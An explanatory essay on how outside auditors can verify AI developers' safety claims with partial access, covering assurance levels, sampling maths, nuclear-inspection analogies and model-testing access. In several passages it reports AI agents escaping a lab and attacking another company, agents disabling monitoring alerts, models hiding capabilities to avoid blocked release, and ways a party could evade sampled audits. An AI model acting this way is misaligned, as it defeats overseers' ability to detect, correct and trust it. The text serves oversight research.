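# Verifying AI developers' safety claims with limited access

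## What a safety claim asserts and what a monitor can see

AI developers regularly publish claims about the safety of their systems. A developer may state that a new model gives no useful help with a cyberattack, or that no experimental system has ever broken out of its test environment. Outsiders can seldom tell from public information whether such claims are true, because the evidence lies in unreleased models, internal logs, training data, data centres and employees' knowledge. Some developers therefore let an outside person or organisation examine part of that evidence and report on it. This monitor, who may be called an evaluator, assessor or auditor, usually has few staff, limited time and access to only some of the records.

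*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) gave the question of how to check developers' claims its present form. More than 80 AI organisations had by then published ethical principles, but these were not binding, and outsiders had no good way to compare a company's conduct with them. The report, written by several dozen researchers from AI companies, universities and policy institutes, proposed that developers make verifiable claims, meaning statements precise enough to turn out false and whose likelihood can be raised or lowered by evidence and argument. This standard is looser than mathematical proof. A monitor could test one of the report's sample claims, "We will adhere to the data usage protocols we have specified", by comparing the protocols with records of data use. Another sample claim is a promise to act in line with society's interests, and it is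 hard to say what observation would contradict that.

The 2020 report also borrowed a method from safety engineering that separates a claim from the evidence for it (test results, design documents, records of the development process) and from the argument that leads from the evidence to the claim. A monitor can find every document genuine and still reject the claim because the argument fails. OpenAI, which employed several of the report's authors, said it would look to adopt some of its ten mechanisms, which include third-party audits and secure hardware. The report concedes in a footnote that some important claims cannot be verified at all.

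### Developer, monitor and public

The developer makes the claim and holds the evidence. The monitor sees part of it. The public, including users, insurers, investors and lawmakers, normally sees only what the monitor publishes.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* shows how information moves from developers to an outside evaluator and then to the public. Each participating developer gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, access to its most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning text that the models write before they answer. The developers also shared unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each developer, then wrote the public version after the developers had approved which confidential information it could disclose. The developers therefore had a say in both what METR received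 and which confidential facts it published.

A contract can at least make the resulting gaps visible. In November 2026 Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, announced that a team of six would work inside OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms at length. OpenAI may ask for confidential material to be removed before publication, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI formally attests that it is true. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. These terms don't determine what Apollo gets to see. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety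 research group Nightingale, objects that none of the embedded assessors has access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

Developers have good reasons for much of their secrecy. Brundage and colleagues (2020) accepted that developers have to protect commercial secrets, personal information and systems that others could misuse, but warned that these concerns can also become an incentive to evade scrutiny. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to expect that more of the important evidence will be confidential in future. Developers may run their most dangerous systems only internally, and they may withhold details of threats and safeguards because criminals could use those details to bypass the safeguards.

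The paper borrows the idea of a transparency-security trade-off from the arms control literature. The information that would convince a monitor is often sensitive, or hard for the developer to separate from sensitive information. For example, a complete training log might show that no forbidden data went into a model, but it would also show a competitor how to build the model. The usual result is a partly observable claim, where the monitor can see only some of the facts that determine whether the claim is true.

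### Five kinds of claim

How much partial access matters depends on what the monitor would have to observe. Claims about a single model are the easiest to check, because the model is there to test and another team can repeat the tests. Brundage and colleagues give a sample audit conclusion: in a three-week evaluation, the auditors found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. This is much weaker than claiming that the system cannot do so. The caution is justified because a model may refuse a harmful request at first and comply after the user has reframed it several times. Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, reports that an Anthropic paper of November 2026 criticised single-prompt tests for about this reason.

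A claim that staff followed a procedure is also fairly easy to check, because the monitor knows which records should exist. Suppose a developer states that it completed its own release checks before it deployed a model. The checks form a finite list, and each should have left a result, a date and a signature. The monitor can read these records, rerun a sample of the tests and interview the people who signed. Somebody may still have backdated a document, and a company can follow a bad procedure exactly.

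A developer's claim that something never happened is harder to verify. One of the four claims that Apollo is to assess at OpenAI is that models "have not attempted subversion during internal use", where subversion means working covertly against the developer's intentions. A single genuine case would refute this. To confirm it, the monitor would need records of all internal use, every attempt would have to leave a trace in those records, and somebody would have to recognise the trace. The absence of known cases is weak evidence unless all these conditions hold.

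In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents left OpenAI's research environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had assured the public of strict control and constant oversight, and that it ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. No court has yet tested these allegations. According to the complaint, OpenAI has said that it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. Between the escape and that notice, an OpenAI employee could have sincerely said that the company knew of no escape.

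A claim that nothing else exists is difficult to verify for a different reason. Suppose a developer says it has carried out no large training runs apart from those it has disclosed. The monitor can inspect every disclosed run in full and learn nothing about an undisclosed one. It needs an independent total to compare with the list, such as the amount of computing power the company owns. If the disclosed runs account for nearly all of that capacity, little is left for a hidden run. Brundage and colleagues call this compute accounting, and their sample conclusion rules out only undisclosed runs above an agreed size. The threshold is essential because a very small run could go unnoticed when the totals are rounded.

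Apollo is also to assess whether the reasoning behind subversion "would be detectable". This is a forecast, so the facts that would decide it do not exist yet. A monitor can stage such behaviour and count how often the safeguards detect it, and Kumari notes that OpenAI has tested its monitoring systems against recorded and simulated incidents. To support the forecast, the results must also hold for incidents that nobody has recorded or imagined. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that it is very hard to make test results informative outside the tested settings. The inference is weaker still when models detect a test and change their behaviour. Mallen still thinks the tests have some value, and he sees fairly strong evidence that current systems do not game their tasks for the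 sake of very long-term goals, but a forecast has to cover later systems too.

If two possible courses of events would leave the monitor with identical evidence, and the claim is true in one and false in the other, no later analysis can tell which one happened. All the hard cases meet this condition, which *ClaimReceipt* (2026), a paper on what records can prove about tests of AI agents, states formally. The paper's experiments are small (one simulated hotel setting and essentially one family of models), but the point is logical and does not depend on them. The paper's software returns "inconclusive" in such cases, and it did so often, because the people who ran the earlier tests had not designed them to answer every later question. This gives a monitor reason to ask, before the work starts, what it would see if the claim were false.

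*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) leaves open who should bear the uncertainty when the record is empty, and whether that should ever count as a violation. Brundage and colleagues answer part of this. They write that if a company refuses access without adequate justification, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as auditing standards in other fields provide. That seems right when the record exists and the company withholds it. It would be harsh on a developer that never had reason to keep the record, and "inconclusive" is the more honest verdict in that case.

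### Error, deception and completeness

A safety claim can be false because the developer made a mistake or because it is lying. Financial auditors distinguish sharply between error and fraud, and Brundage and colleagues apply the distinction to AI. The same check can be good at finding mistakes and nearly useless against lies. Mistakes can occur anywhere, including in the files the monitor happens to open, but a developer that intends to deceive and knows roughly how the monitor works will put the violation somewhere else.

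From outside, it can be hard to tell whether a company ignored warning signs or missed them. The California complaint alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" the warning signs, which leaves open whether the company knew about them. The Associated Press reports in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that the state calls the company's safety promises deceptive. OpenAI replies that it has made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the problem, and that the lawsuit singles it out for a challenge every major AI company has identified.

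The deception can also come from the AI system itself. According to the Associated Press, the Attorney General cites OpenAI's October 2026 disclosure that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A developer in that position might hand over a false record in good faith, so a monitor could not conclude from the staff's evident honesty that the log is reliable.

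Records can be correct without being complete. Completeness means that the developer has shown the monitor all the records, models or sites that exist. A log may contain a wrong figure, or a list may omit a server, either by mistake or on purpose. Reading the records closely can help the monitor find the wrong figure, but not the missing server.

Brundage and colleagues describe how an audit can mislead even when all its findings are accurate. A developer usually has several models, including intermediate versions, research models, variants for particular customers and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Readers may therefore learn little about the riskiest model from an accurate report on the best-known one. Small acts can also have large effects, such as when someone disables a safety feature or carries a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model)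 out of a data centre on a USB stick. The authors think it is difficult, if not impossible, to assess a company's overall risk with high confidence by studying a single system.

Incident counts have the same problem. California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. Even if accurate, that figure is a minimum, because it can include only the cases that somebody noticed.

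### How much a clean report should change a reader's mind

The value of a clean report depends on the detection probability, the chance that the check finds a violation if there is one. Suppose a reader thinks beforehand that a claim is 80% likely to be true, and the check never raises a false alarm. Of 100 such claims, 80 are true and 20 are false. A check that catches 60% of false claims exposes 12 and misses 8. That leaves 88 clean reports, 80 of them about true claims, so a clean report raises the reader's confidence to 80/88, or about 91%. A check that catches only 10% exposes 2 false claims and misses 18, so a clean report raises confidence to 80/98, or about 82%. That is a gain of less than two percentage points, even if the check took months and produced a long report.

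In general, if p is the probability that the claim is true before the check and d is the detection probability, then after a clean report

P(true | clean) = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − d)).

To raise a reader's confidence from 80% to 95%, the check would have to catch about 79% of false claims, and to raise it to 99%, about 96%. If the evidence would look the same whether or not the claim were true, d is zero and the reader stays at 80%. A sceptic who starts at 50% gets only to about 71% with the check that catches 60%, so two readers can agree about a report's quality and still reasonably disagree about the claim.

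False alarms would mostly affect adverse reports. If the 60% check also wrongly flagged one true claim in ten, a clean report would still give the reader 90% confidence that the claim is true. But an adverse report would be right only 60% of the time, because the check would flag 8 true claims along with the 12 false ones.

The single figure d also does not distinguish error from deception. Suppose 16 of the 20 false claims are honest mistakes and 4 are lies, and the check finds 12 of the mistakes and none of the lies. Its overall detection probability is still 60%, but 4 of the 8 false claims that pass are lies, compared with 4 of the original 20. Readers therefore need to know which kind of falsehood a monitor's reported detection rate applies to.

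### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit state how much confidence it supports, and they define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for doing so. The levels differ partly in access. With black-box access, the monitor can only query a model. Grey-box access adds some internal information or controls, and white-box access includes the weights and internal workings. The last column of the table shows what Brundage and colleagues expected in January 2026.

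| Level | Duration | Typical access | Can detect | Cannot detect | Feasible when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box queries to several model versions, with the option to switch some safety filters off; some internal documents; written statements by the company | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents; basic failures of safeguards | Capabilities that need sophisticated testing; gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems or training runs; any intentional concealment | Already, with early pilots complete |
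| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of training and testing logs; records of computing use; safety documents; staff interviews | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; cherry-picked test results; basic security failures | Problems in unsampled areas; long-running concealment; undisclosed runs or "shadow" systems; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, given investment in confidentiality protocols and standard methods |
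| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; detailed logs and compute accounts; authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment and corner-cutting; undisclosed major training runs, if compute accounting is adequate; material misrepresentation | Extremely sophisticated deception that compromises the monitoring or involves several colluding parties; compromised hardware supply chains | Uncertain; possibly early 2027 if large investments began soon |
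| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full access for several independent teams; tamper-evident logs; inspections of sites at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs and selective disclosure | Entirely new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Uncertain; possibly late 2027 on the same condition |

Brundage and colleagues state that auditors at AAL-2 still assume that the sampled areas are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving them. This level is the most open to misreading, because its auditors check so much that a reader could easily suppose they would expose a dishonest company. They work for months, draw mainly on evidence they have gathered themselves, repeat some of the company's internal tests and check that the model they examined is the one the company has deployed. If a developer steers them towards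 its tidiest projects, both assumptions are false, yet every finding in the report may still be accurate.

The sample conclusions generally address harder claims at higher levels. The AAL-1 conclusion concerns what one system did under test, and the AAL-2 conclusion concerns whether the company followed its release procedure. AAL-3 is the first level at which the auditors say that no undisclosed training run above a threshold exists. The AAL-4 example is a finding that a company kept to restrictions on training models for dangerous capabilities, even allowing for attempts at evasion. None of the four is a prediction of how a model will behave. Even at AAL-3, the best available methods for making models behave as intended may have unknown weaknesses, because full access to a company does not give auditors knowledge that the whole field lacks.

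In January 2026 the authors knew of only a few assessments that reached even AAL-1, including METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the two highest levels.

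## Checking a sample of records: how likely a violation is to be found

A monitor with thousands of records to check and time for only a few hundred will usually draw a sample. Sampling is one of the few methods for which the monitor can calculate the detection probability before starting. The calculation uses the number of records on the list (N), the number the monitor will read (n), and the number of bad records a violation would leave on the list (m). A record might be the log of one session with an AI agent, and a bad record might be the log of one in which the agent switched off its monitoring.

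There are C(N, n) ways to choose n records from N, and C(N − m, n) of them include no bad record. If every choice is equally likely, the chance of finding at least one bad record is

d = 1 − C(N − m, n) / C(N, n).

If a monitor draws n records at random from a list of N, and m of the N are bad, each draw has about an m/N chance of hitting a bad record when the sample is a small part of the list. The monitor misses the violation only if none of the n draws hits a bad record, so the chance of finding it is about 1 − (1 − m/N)^n.

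If 1% of the records in a list of 10,000 are bad, a monitor who checks 300 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only one record is bad, the chance of finding it is 3%, because the monitor reads 3% of the list.

| Bad records among 10,000 | 100 checks | 300 checks | 1,000 checks | 3,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 3% | 10% | 30% |
| 10 | 10% | 26% | 65% | 97% |
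| 100 | 64% | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

At twenty minutes a record, 300 checks take 100 hours, or two and a half weeks for one person. To find a single bad record with 95% probability, the monitor would have to read 9,500 records, which would take one person more than a year and a half.

If n random checks find no violations, the monitor can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate of bad records is below about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. The limit is the rate r at which a clean sample would occur only 5% of the time, so (1 − r)^n = 0.05. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, r is about 3/n. After 300 clean checks the limit is 1%, so a list of 10,000 records could still contain nearly 100 bad ones.

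A clean sample of 300 records is therefore good evidence that staff completed the required checks in at least 99% of cases, but very weak evidence that something never happened. If the sample had a 3% chance of detecting a violation, a clean result would raise a reader's confidence that none occurred from 80% to only 80.5%.

Some kinds of violation leave more bad records than others. Hundreds of agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. If 300 agents in such an incident each left one bad log in a shared set of 100,000, a monitor reading 1,000 of those logs at random would have a 95% chance of opening at least one bad log. An employee who copies a model's weights once might leave only one bad log in the set, and the same monitor would have a 1% chance of opening it.

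### Unrecognised and missing records

These figures assume that the monitor recognises every bad record it reads. A reader of agent logs may miss some, because sabotage can look like ordinary debugging. If the monitor recognises a bad record with probability q, the chance of finding a violation on each draw falls from m/N to qm/N. If q is one half, 300 checks find a 1% violation rate only 78% of the time, and the monitor needs about 600 checks to get back to 95%. If there is only one bad record, even reading the whole list gives the monitor only a 50% chance of noticing it. A second reader would raise that to 75% if the two readers' mistakes were independent, but both are likely to miss a well-disguised record.

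A monitor can estimate q by secretly adding records with known violations to those the readers check and counting how many of them the readers flag. The estimate will be too high if real violations are better hidden than the planted ones.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), who check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, have the same difficulty with their instruments. They measure a sample of the items that a state has declared. *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards* (Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, 2021) splits the detection probability into the chance of selecting a defective item and the chance of identifying it once selected. Inspectors treat an item as defective if the measurement differs from the declared value by more than three times the instrument's standard error. If someone removed a fifth of the uranium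 from a cylinder, an instrument with a 15% error would detect the loss only about 2% of the time, because the measured shortfall would have to exceed 45%. An instrument with a 2% error would almost always detect it, but accurate measurements tend to take more effort, so inspectors make fewer of them.

Inspectors can combine a crude check of many records with a careful check of a few. Sanborn's *Multi-Level Attributes Sampling Schemes for Material Accountancy Verification* shows how to combine any number of measurement methods in one scheme with a guaranteed detection probability. A monitor of AI logs could likewise run a crude automated classifier over all 10,000 records and have experts read a random sample of 300. Suppose one record is bad. If the experts recognise 90% of the bad records they read, their chance of finding it is 2.7%. If the classifier catches 10% of bad records, independently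 of the experts, the combined chance is about 12%. Most of that chance comes from the classifier, because it checks every record, although somebody then has to follow up its false alarms.

Checking a sample can't find bad records that the developer has left off the list. If the developer leaves off every bad record, m is zero for the list the monitor sees, so d is zero even if the monitor reads every entry. A developer that instead removes 99 of 100 bad records still cuts the monitor's chance of finding one with 300 checks from 95% to 3%.

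After the discovery of Iraq's undeclared nuclear programme, the IAEA began work in 1993 on verifying that states' declarations were complete as well as correct. It looks for secret facilities through a separate effort rather than by sampling the declared items more heavily. *Performance Targets for IAEA Detection of Undeclared Nuclear Activities* (Arno, 2022) describes how the agency assesses what a state is technically able to build and then looks for signs of undeclared activity, both from headquarters and in the field.

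Sampling can still help show whether logs are missing if the monitor draws the sample from a different source. Suppose the monitor picks 300 entries at random from the bills for a developer's rented servers and looks for the matching agent logs. If every log is there, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of the billing entries lack a log. This check covers only billed activity, so it would miss a run on the developer's own machines.

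### Drawing the sample

The formula for d holds only if every set of n records is equally likely to be drawn. A developer that chooses the records itself can avoid the one that shows a violation. A fixed rule, such as checking every thirty-third record, is hardly better once the developer knows it. The monitor therefore has to draw the sample, using random numbers that the developer can't predict.

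The monitor also has to draw the sample after the developer has locked the full list of records and their contents. The developer can lock them with a cryptographic commitment, a short code that later shows whether a record has changed. If the developer learns the selection before locking the records, it need only clean up the 300 that the monitor will read. Once the monitor has drawn the sample, the developer should hand over the selected records immediately. A record forged before the list was locked can still go undetected if the reader doesn't recognise it as a forgery.

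The IAEA's safeguards glossary lists physical versions of the same tricks. A state might borrow nuclear material from another facility for the duration of an inspection, or put dummy fuel assemblies in place of missing ones. Inspectors can isolate, or "freeze", unverified material until they can measure it. The glossary also lists obstruction of the inspectors' access. In an audit of AI logs, a developer might obstruct access by reporting that a selected file is corrupted. If the monitor just draws a replacement, the developer can keep a record that shows a violation out of the sample, so the monitor and developer should agree beforehand that a missing record counts as a failed check or at least appears in the report.

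Simple random sampling gives every record the same chance of being checked, which is inefficient if some kinds are much more dangerous than others. In stratified sampling, the monitor divides the records into groups, or strata, and samples each one separately. In risk-weighted sampling, it draws more heavily from the strata where it expects more violations or worse ones. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 logs come from agents with permission to change the company's code, and the monitor thinks there is an 80% chance that any violation would be in this group. It uses 200 of its 300 checks on these 500 logs and the other 100 on the remaining 9,500. If there is a single bad record, the monitor has a 40% chance of finding it if it is in the first group and about a 1% chance if it is in the second. Overall, the chance is 32%, compared with 3% under simple random sampling.

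The gain depends on the 80% estimate, which is reasonable for accidents. A developer that wants to hide a violation and knows the sampling weights can route it through a routine session, where the chance of detection is now a third of what it was. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) reports a mathematical analysis which recommends that an inspector facing such an opponent put the most effort into the strata where a violator would gain the most, which is also where violations concentrate. For AI logs, this means weighting by what the developer could gain from a violation, rather than by where earlier audits found mistakes, while still checking some records in every stratum.

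Avenhaus also gives an example of a sample that was less random than it looked. In 1997 the city treasurer of Munich complained that ticket inspectors on public transport brought in only about half of what they cost. Inspections were about as frequent as the theory recommends, but Avenhaus suggests that revenue fell short partly because habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before they could check anyone.

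### Nuclear inspections and financial audits

The IAEA plans its samples around the smallest diversion worth catching, which it calls a significant quantity. This is the approximate amount of material from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded, and for plutonium it is 8 kg. From the amount of material in each item, inspectors can work out m, the number of items a state would have to empty to collect that much. Krieger and Burr explain in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* that the agency then sets the sample size using an approximation to the exact formula.

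Each bad item stays out of the sample with probability 1 − n/N, so all m of them stay out with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^m. If β is the chance of missing the diversion that the inspectors are willing to accept, setting the two equal gives

n = N(1 − β^(1/m)).

Bevill and colleagues use a made-up enrichment plant whose figures they call representative of real calculations. It holds 700 cylinders, each containing 5,333 kg of depleted uranium. A significant quantity of depleted uranium is 20 tonnes, so a diverter has to empty at least four cylinders to get that much. Inspectors must check 112 cylinders to have a 50% chance of selecting at least one of the four, and 307 to have a 90% chance. If one cylinder were enough for a bomb, they would have to check 350 for a 50% chance and 630 for a 90% chance.

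The IAEA sets its detection probabilities as performance targets, and they can be fairly low. In its glossary's example for fresh reactor fuel, inspectors count all the items and carry out a check with a 50% chance of detecting gross defects, where most or all of the material is missing. A 50% chance is a stronger deterrent when inspections are repeated. If the material stays missing and inspectors draw a fresh sample each time, they have a 94% chance of finding the diversion within four inspections.

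Bevill and colleagues also show that a diverter can lower the odds of detection by taking material from more than one stratum. Inspectors assume that the diverter picks whatever number of items is hardest to detect, from emptying a few cylinders to taking a little from many, and they report the detection probability for that worst case. Traditionally they calculate it for each stratum separately. In the example plant, they measure 44 of the 500 cylinders of enriched uranium. A diverter who took a significant quantity from two enriched cylinders would run a risk of about 17% that the inspectors selected at least one of them. The diverter's best plan is to take nearly everything from one enriched cylinder, at a risk of 44 in 500, or 8.8%, and the rest from depleted uranium, at a further risk of 2.6%. The combined risk is only 11.2%. An AI monitor that reports a separate detection rate for each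 type of log may overstate its chances in the same way if the developer can spread a violation over several types.

A more basic difference is that physics sets a minimum for m in nuclear inspections, because a state can't make a bomb from a few grams of plutonium. Some AI violations have a comparable minimum size. A large secret training run occupies many machines for weeks, so it would leave many entries in a complete record of computer use. Other violations, such as the theft of a model's weights, may leave only one entry. Before adopting the IAEA's method, a monitor and a developer would have to agree on the smallest violation that matters and the minimum number of records it would affect.

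The calculation also requires records of roughly equal size. Jaech and Donoho (1989), in *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous*, note that the IAEA's usual formula assumes equal weights for all the items in a stratum, and that this is generally untrue to some extent. AI logs surely vary more in size, since one agent's log from a week of work may contain more actions than thousands of short chats. It may therefore be better to sample actions or hours of activity than files.

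Financial auditors use much the same mathematics for a different purpose. *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2022), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), covers audits of financial records and of internal controls, the routine checks by which a company catches its own mistakes. Its sampling plans test what proportion of items fail to meet a requirement. The auditor draws one sample and takes a second only if the first is inconclusive. The auditor can also keep the expected amount of work low by taking account of earlier results, through what ISO calls a trust level.

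This suits errors, which tend to recur. If an auditor can tolerate an error rate of up to 5%, 59 checks without an error are enough for 95% confidence that the true rate is lower. But if only one of the same 10,000 records is forged, 59 checks have a 0.6% chance of finding it. Reducing samples after good results is also riskier when the developer may be lying, because it could behave well for several audits and cheat once the samples are smaller. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) distinguishes its subject from quality control on the grounds that quality control involves no strategic adversary.

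AI auditors who borrow sampling methods from accounting should therefore say what they are trying to detect. Checking whether staff signed off their safety tests is an ordinary audit of internal controls, and 59 or 300 records may be plenty. A search for one concealed event requires the calculation that nuclear inspectors use, which will often show that sampling alone has little chance of finding it.

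### When a violation does not pay

A check that would probably miss a violation may still deter one. Suppose a developer gains g from a violation that nobody detects and loses L if the monitor detects it, compared with a developer that complies. If p is the probability of detection, the expected result of violating is (1 − p)g − pL. This is negative, so that violating does not pay, if

p > g / (g + L).

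If the penalty equals the gain from a violation, the chance of detection, p, must exceed 50% to deter it. With 300 checks and one bad record in 10,000, p is 3%, so the penalty must exceed about 32 times the gain. For a violation that saved the company $100 million, the penalty would have to be more than $3.2 billion.

The formula assumes that a developer loses its gain when the monitor catches it. Often the developer would keep the gain, for example by keeping a model it trained on forbidden data, and the penalty would then have to exceed g/p. At a 3% detection probability this makes little difference (33 times the gain instead of 32), but at 95% the required penalty rises from about a twentieth of the gain to slightly more than the whole gain. The formula also assumes that detection always leads to the penalty. If only half of all findings have consequences, a 3% chance of detection is in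 effect 1.5%, and the penalty has to be 66 times the gain.

Checking a small sample of records may still limit how much a developer cheats. Suppose a developer that gets caught loses everything it gained from cheating and also pays a penalty of ten times the gain from one violation. If the monitor checks 300 of 10,000 records, the developer profits on average from a single violation, and its expected profit is highest at about 23 violations. With 100 violations it would expect to lose money, because the monitor would almost certainly find at least one.

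The condition on p comes from the theory of inspection games, which began with arms control studies in the 1960s. An inspection game is a mathematical model of an inspector with limited resources and another party that may profit from breaking a rule. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes the ideal result as an inspection scheme that induces the other party to behave legally. Avenhaus derives the condition for a state that has signed an arms control treaty, and the same condition applies to his example of ticket inspectors. A passenger gains nothing on average by dodging the fare if the chance of inspection is at least the fare divided by the fine, which is 5% for a fare of 3 euros and a fine of 60.

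The ticket game also shows why some cheating can persist. If every passenger paid, an inspector who had to cover his costs from fines would stop checking, and passengers would then stop paying. In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone, the inspector checks some of the time and some passengers dodge the fare. The share who dodge equals the cost of an inspection divided by the fine. An organisation monitoring AI developers could face similar pressure to check less if, after two years of clean reports, its funders question paying for so many checks.

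The theory's remedy is for the inspector to commit to a policy in advance, which the literature calls inspector leadership. *Recursive inspection games* (von Stengel, 2016) analyzes an inspector who has a fixed number of inspections to spread over a longer period. If the inspector commits to a random schedule, the other party behaves legally as long as inspections remain. This suggests that a monitor should avoid a contract that lets the developer know when the last visit is over.

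Timing matters too, because violators sometimes gain more the longer a violation lasts. Avenhaus and Krieger analyze a case that fits a yearly audit. A thorough inspection at the end of the year finds any violation, and the inspector can add one surprise visit at the end of the first, second or third quarter. Without the visit, a violation that begins in January lasts twelve months. The inspector's best plan is to visit after the first quarter with probability 1/3, after the second with probability 1/2 and after the third with probability 1/6. The violation then lasts five and a half months on average, whether it starts in January, April or July. The penalty needed to deter it falls in proportion, from four times the gain per quarter to a little under twice that gain.

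These probabilities do not depend on the size of the gain or the penalty, so the inspector can use the plan without knowing either. This is useful because Avenhaus and Krieger expect that inspectors can often estimate the gain and penalty only roughly. The plan cannot guarantee deterrence, though, since that still depends on whether the penalty is large enough for the party being inspected. Avenhaus and Krieger report that IAEA administrators wanted to use one detection probability for states with different incentives. The statistician Carl Bennett said that the administrators were "looking for a technical solution of a political problem". AI developers also differ in how much they would gain from a shortcut, and one about to lose its lead may gain far more than it would have a year earlier.

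False alarms weaken deterrence, because a developer that may be punished anyway has less reason to comply. In Avenhaus's model, if a compliant developer faces a false alarm with probability a and loses F when one occurs, the detection probability p must exceed (g + aF)/(g + L) to deter a violation. Suppose the penalty L is ten times the gain g, F is half of L, and a is 10%. The required detection probability is then about 14%, up from 9% without false alarms.

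The main objection to relying on deterrence for AI is that L may be far too small. Where an audit is voluntary, an adverse report mostly damages the developer's reputation, and that damage is unlikely to equal 32 times the value of a shortcut in a close race. Courts can impose heavier penalties, and California is seeking civil penalties from OpenAI, but that lawsuit followed an attack on another company rather than a monitor's sample. Deterrence also doesn't prevent honest mistakes, or harm from an AI system that acts against its developer and doesn't bear the penalty.

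The objection is weaker for individual employees. A manager who backdates a test result may gain little personally and could lose a career, so even a small chance of detection might be enough to deter them. This would help with violations that staff commit on their own, but much less with those that the company's leaders order and are prepared to reward.

For the company itself, raising p, the chance of finding a violation, is more promising. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that no single method is foolproof but that several together can cover one another's weaknesses. The methods they list include interviews with a developer's staff and audits of its documents and training transcripts. If five independent methods each had a 20% chance of catching a violation, together they would have a 67% chance, and a penalty of half the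 gain would be enough to deter it. This calculation holds only if the methods are independent. If all five start from the same list of systems and the developer has left one off, they have no chance of catching a violation in that system.

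## Testing a model through restricted access

A monitor can also test the model itself. Other teams can repeat these tests, which don't depend on the developer's records being complete, but what the tests can show depends on how much access the developer gives. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice asks its signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means in practice. To make the term more concrete, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates access to the model, information about it and time to test it, each of which a developer can grant or refuse.

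### What each kind of access adds

A monitor who can only query a model can find some dangerous answers and some ways around the safeguards, but nobody can try more than a tiny share of the possible prompts. The safeguards can also hide the model's capabilities. If a model doesn't explain how to grow a pathogen, the monitor can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or a safety filter, usually a separate program that screens prompts and replies, blocked the answer.

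Switching the filters off removes only part of this ambiguity, because developers also train the model itself to refuse. The monitor therefore also needs a "helpful-only" version, which answers harmful requests like any others. OpenAI writes in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside testers in cybersecurity and biosafety have worked with models both with and without safety mitigations.

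The model's reasoning text helps the monitor interpret a failure. If the model gets a chemistry question wrong after an honest calculation, it probably can't solve the problem, but if it first writes that a high score might block its release, it may well be able to. The monitor can also compare checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training. If an early checkpoint could do something and the final one fails, training may have taught the model to refuse or hide the skill rather than removing it.

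Fine-tuning lets the monitor train the model further on examples the monitor chooses. If the model can do a dangerous task well after a little training, it probably had most of the ability already. Charnock and colleagues therefore expect fine-tuning to give a more reliable upper bound on what a model can do.

Some interfaces also report log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each piece of text. Suppose a model would give one particular harmful reply once in 100,000 attempts. By the rule of three, a monitor who can only query the model would need about 300,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing that reply. If the interface reports probabilities for text that the monitor supplies, the monitor can find the reply's probability with one calculation, but only for that exact wording.

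Access to the weights lets the monitor see the model's activations (the numbers inside the network as it processes a prompt) and its gradients, which show how small changes would affect the output. The monitor can then search systematically for inputs that trigger bad behaviour instead of guessing them. It can also change the activations and see how the output changes.

Each deeper level of access carries more risk for the developer. An evaluator can use log-probabilities to work out a model's size and parts of its design, and activations and gradients may help a thief reconstruct some of the weights. Charnock and colleagues think developers can reduce these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers and letting evaluators run deeper analyses through an interface or on site.

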